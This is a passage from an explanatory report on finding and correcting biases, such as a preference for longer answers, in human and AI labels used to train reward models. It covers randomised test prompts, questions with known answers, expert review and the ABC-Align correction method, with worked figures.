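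Where the assumption is safe, a developer can reveal a hidden bias by varying the irrelevant feature at random. In the 500-metre bridge example again, half of the evaluators see a prompt with a guess of 200 metres and half see one with a guess of 900. Both groups then choose between an answer of 300 metres and one of 700, which are equally wrong. If the first group chooses 300 more often than the second, the guess has influenced their judgement, and almost nobody would defend that influence. Ordinary preference data wouldn't reveal this, because each prompt usually appears with only one guess.

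### Questions with known answers

For other biases, developers need evidence from outside the comparisons. They can get some by mixing in questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one that studied repeated questions, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest. Their experiment with 90 annotators compared such questions with the attention checks common in surveys, which tell people to select a particular option. The realistic questions better separated people who did well on the ordinary questions from people who did badly.

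One suggested way to find suitable questions is to have a reward model pick the comparisons it is most certain about and ask experts to check them. On most of six public datasets, a strong reward model agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most certain tenth.

This is a reasonable way to catch careless annotators, but it could hide a shared bias. Suppose the reward model has learned to add 0.5 to an answer's score for every 100 words. If one answer is better by 1 point and 600 words longer, the reward model scores it 4 points higher and rates it as almost certain to be the right choice. Evaluators with the same length preference will pick it 98% of the time and unbiased ones only 73%, so the biased evaluators would look like the better annotators.

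A test for bias should include questions where the bias leads to the wrong answer. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by 3, and the lengths differ by 600 words.

| Evaluator | Right when the better answer is longer | Right when the better answer is shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Adds 0.5 per 100 words | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

The two middle columns show that nearly all the evaluator's mistakes go in one direction, and give an estimate of how much the evaluator overvalues length. From the average alone, the evaluator would seem to make random mistakes on a quarter of the questions.

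Even well-chosen questions with known answers can miss bias, because they are usually easy and evaluators may be most biased on hard questions. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers were less reliable at rejecting misconceptions that were harder to spot. Evaluators who pass every test on easy facts might still reward agreement on questions they can't check.

### Expert review

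Experts can judge questions that have no answer key, but two careful people may reasonably disagree. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this weakens a comparison between annotators and experts. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer A, and experts divide in the same way. A careful annotator will then agree with an expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and someone who tosses a coin will agree 50% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 420 expert judgements, compared with about ten questions if the test uses repeated questions instead.

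The paper estimates that 100 to 500 samples per annotator are needed on three real preference datasets where many comparisons were close, even if the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. Far fewer were enough on a fourth dataset with clearer preferences. The paper concludes that companies should rely more on repeated questions.

That is good advice for detecting carelessness, the only kind of error in their model, but not for detecting bias. Repeated questions would only confirm that a biased annotator is consistent, while an expert who checks the facts can notice that the annotator keeps choosing long answers with errors in them. An expert who skims may also favour long answers and miss the bias. Reviewers can pool their checks across the group to find a shared bias, because they don't need to assess each annotator separately.

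### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

A small set of trusted labels can help correct a bias as well as reveal it. Frankel and colleagues use such a set to correct a much larger set of labels from an AI evaluator. Their method, ABC-Align, builds on prediction-powered inference, which measures the AI evaluator's error on the trusted examples and subtracts it from the evaluator's other labels.

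Suppose people and the AI evaluator judge the same small set of comparisons. People choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the AI evaluator 70%. On a much larger set that only the AI evaluator has judged, it chooses the longer answer 72% of the time. The corrected estimate of how often people would choose the longer answer on the larger set is 72 − (70 − 55), or 57%.

The correction is only as precise as the small set allows. If there are 50 trusted comparisons, and the people and the AI evaluator disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error of the 15-point correction is about seven points. Adding more AI labels won't reduce it. ABC-Align therefore applies only part of the correction when the bias is small relative to this uncertainty. The ideal fraction is

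squared bias / (squared bias + variance of the correction)

The fraction here is about 0.83. If the bias were only 3 points and the correction were as uncertain as it is here, the fraction would be about 0.17, because a full correction would add more random error than the bias it removed. The actual method works with gradients, which specify how to change the reward model at each training step, and the program adjusts the fraction during training.

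Frankel and colleagues tested this on a public preference dataset, keeping the original labels for 5% of the comparisons. Small reward models labelled the rest, and they tended to disagree with people about wordy or heavily formatted answers. One method in the table pools all the labels without correcting them, and another always applies the correction in full. The figures show how often the resulting reward model matched the original labels on new pairs.

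| AI evaluator's agreement with original labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weaker evaluators, pooling did worse than discarding the AI labels. ABC-Align did best in every row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because differences of a few points may reflect chance or other details of training. It did better with the evaluator that agreed 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82%. It also gained five points from an evaluator that did no better than chance, whose labels contained little or no information about people's preferences. Most of the paper's other tests on language models flipped labels at random, so they provide little evidence about bias.

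ABC-Align also treats the trusted labels as correct. If the people who provided them favour long answers too, it will remove only the part of the AI evaluator's bias that they don't share. The test won't detect the rest, because it uses labels from the same source. The trusted labels have to come from a better process, such as experts with time to check each claim.

A small trusted set may also miss a small bias. If evaluators should be evenly split between two kinds of answer but actually favour one of them 53% of the time, a developer needs about 2,200 trusted labels for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Yet a bias of that size more than triples the odds of the favoured answer when the KL penalty is 0.1, according to the formula for ideal training given earlier.
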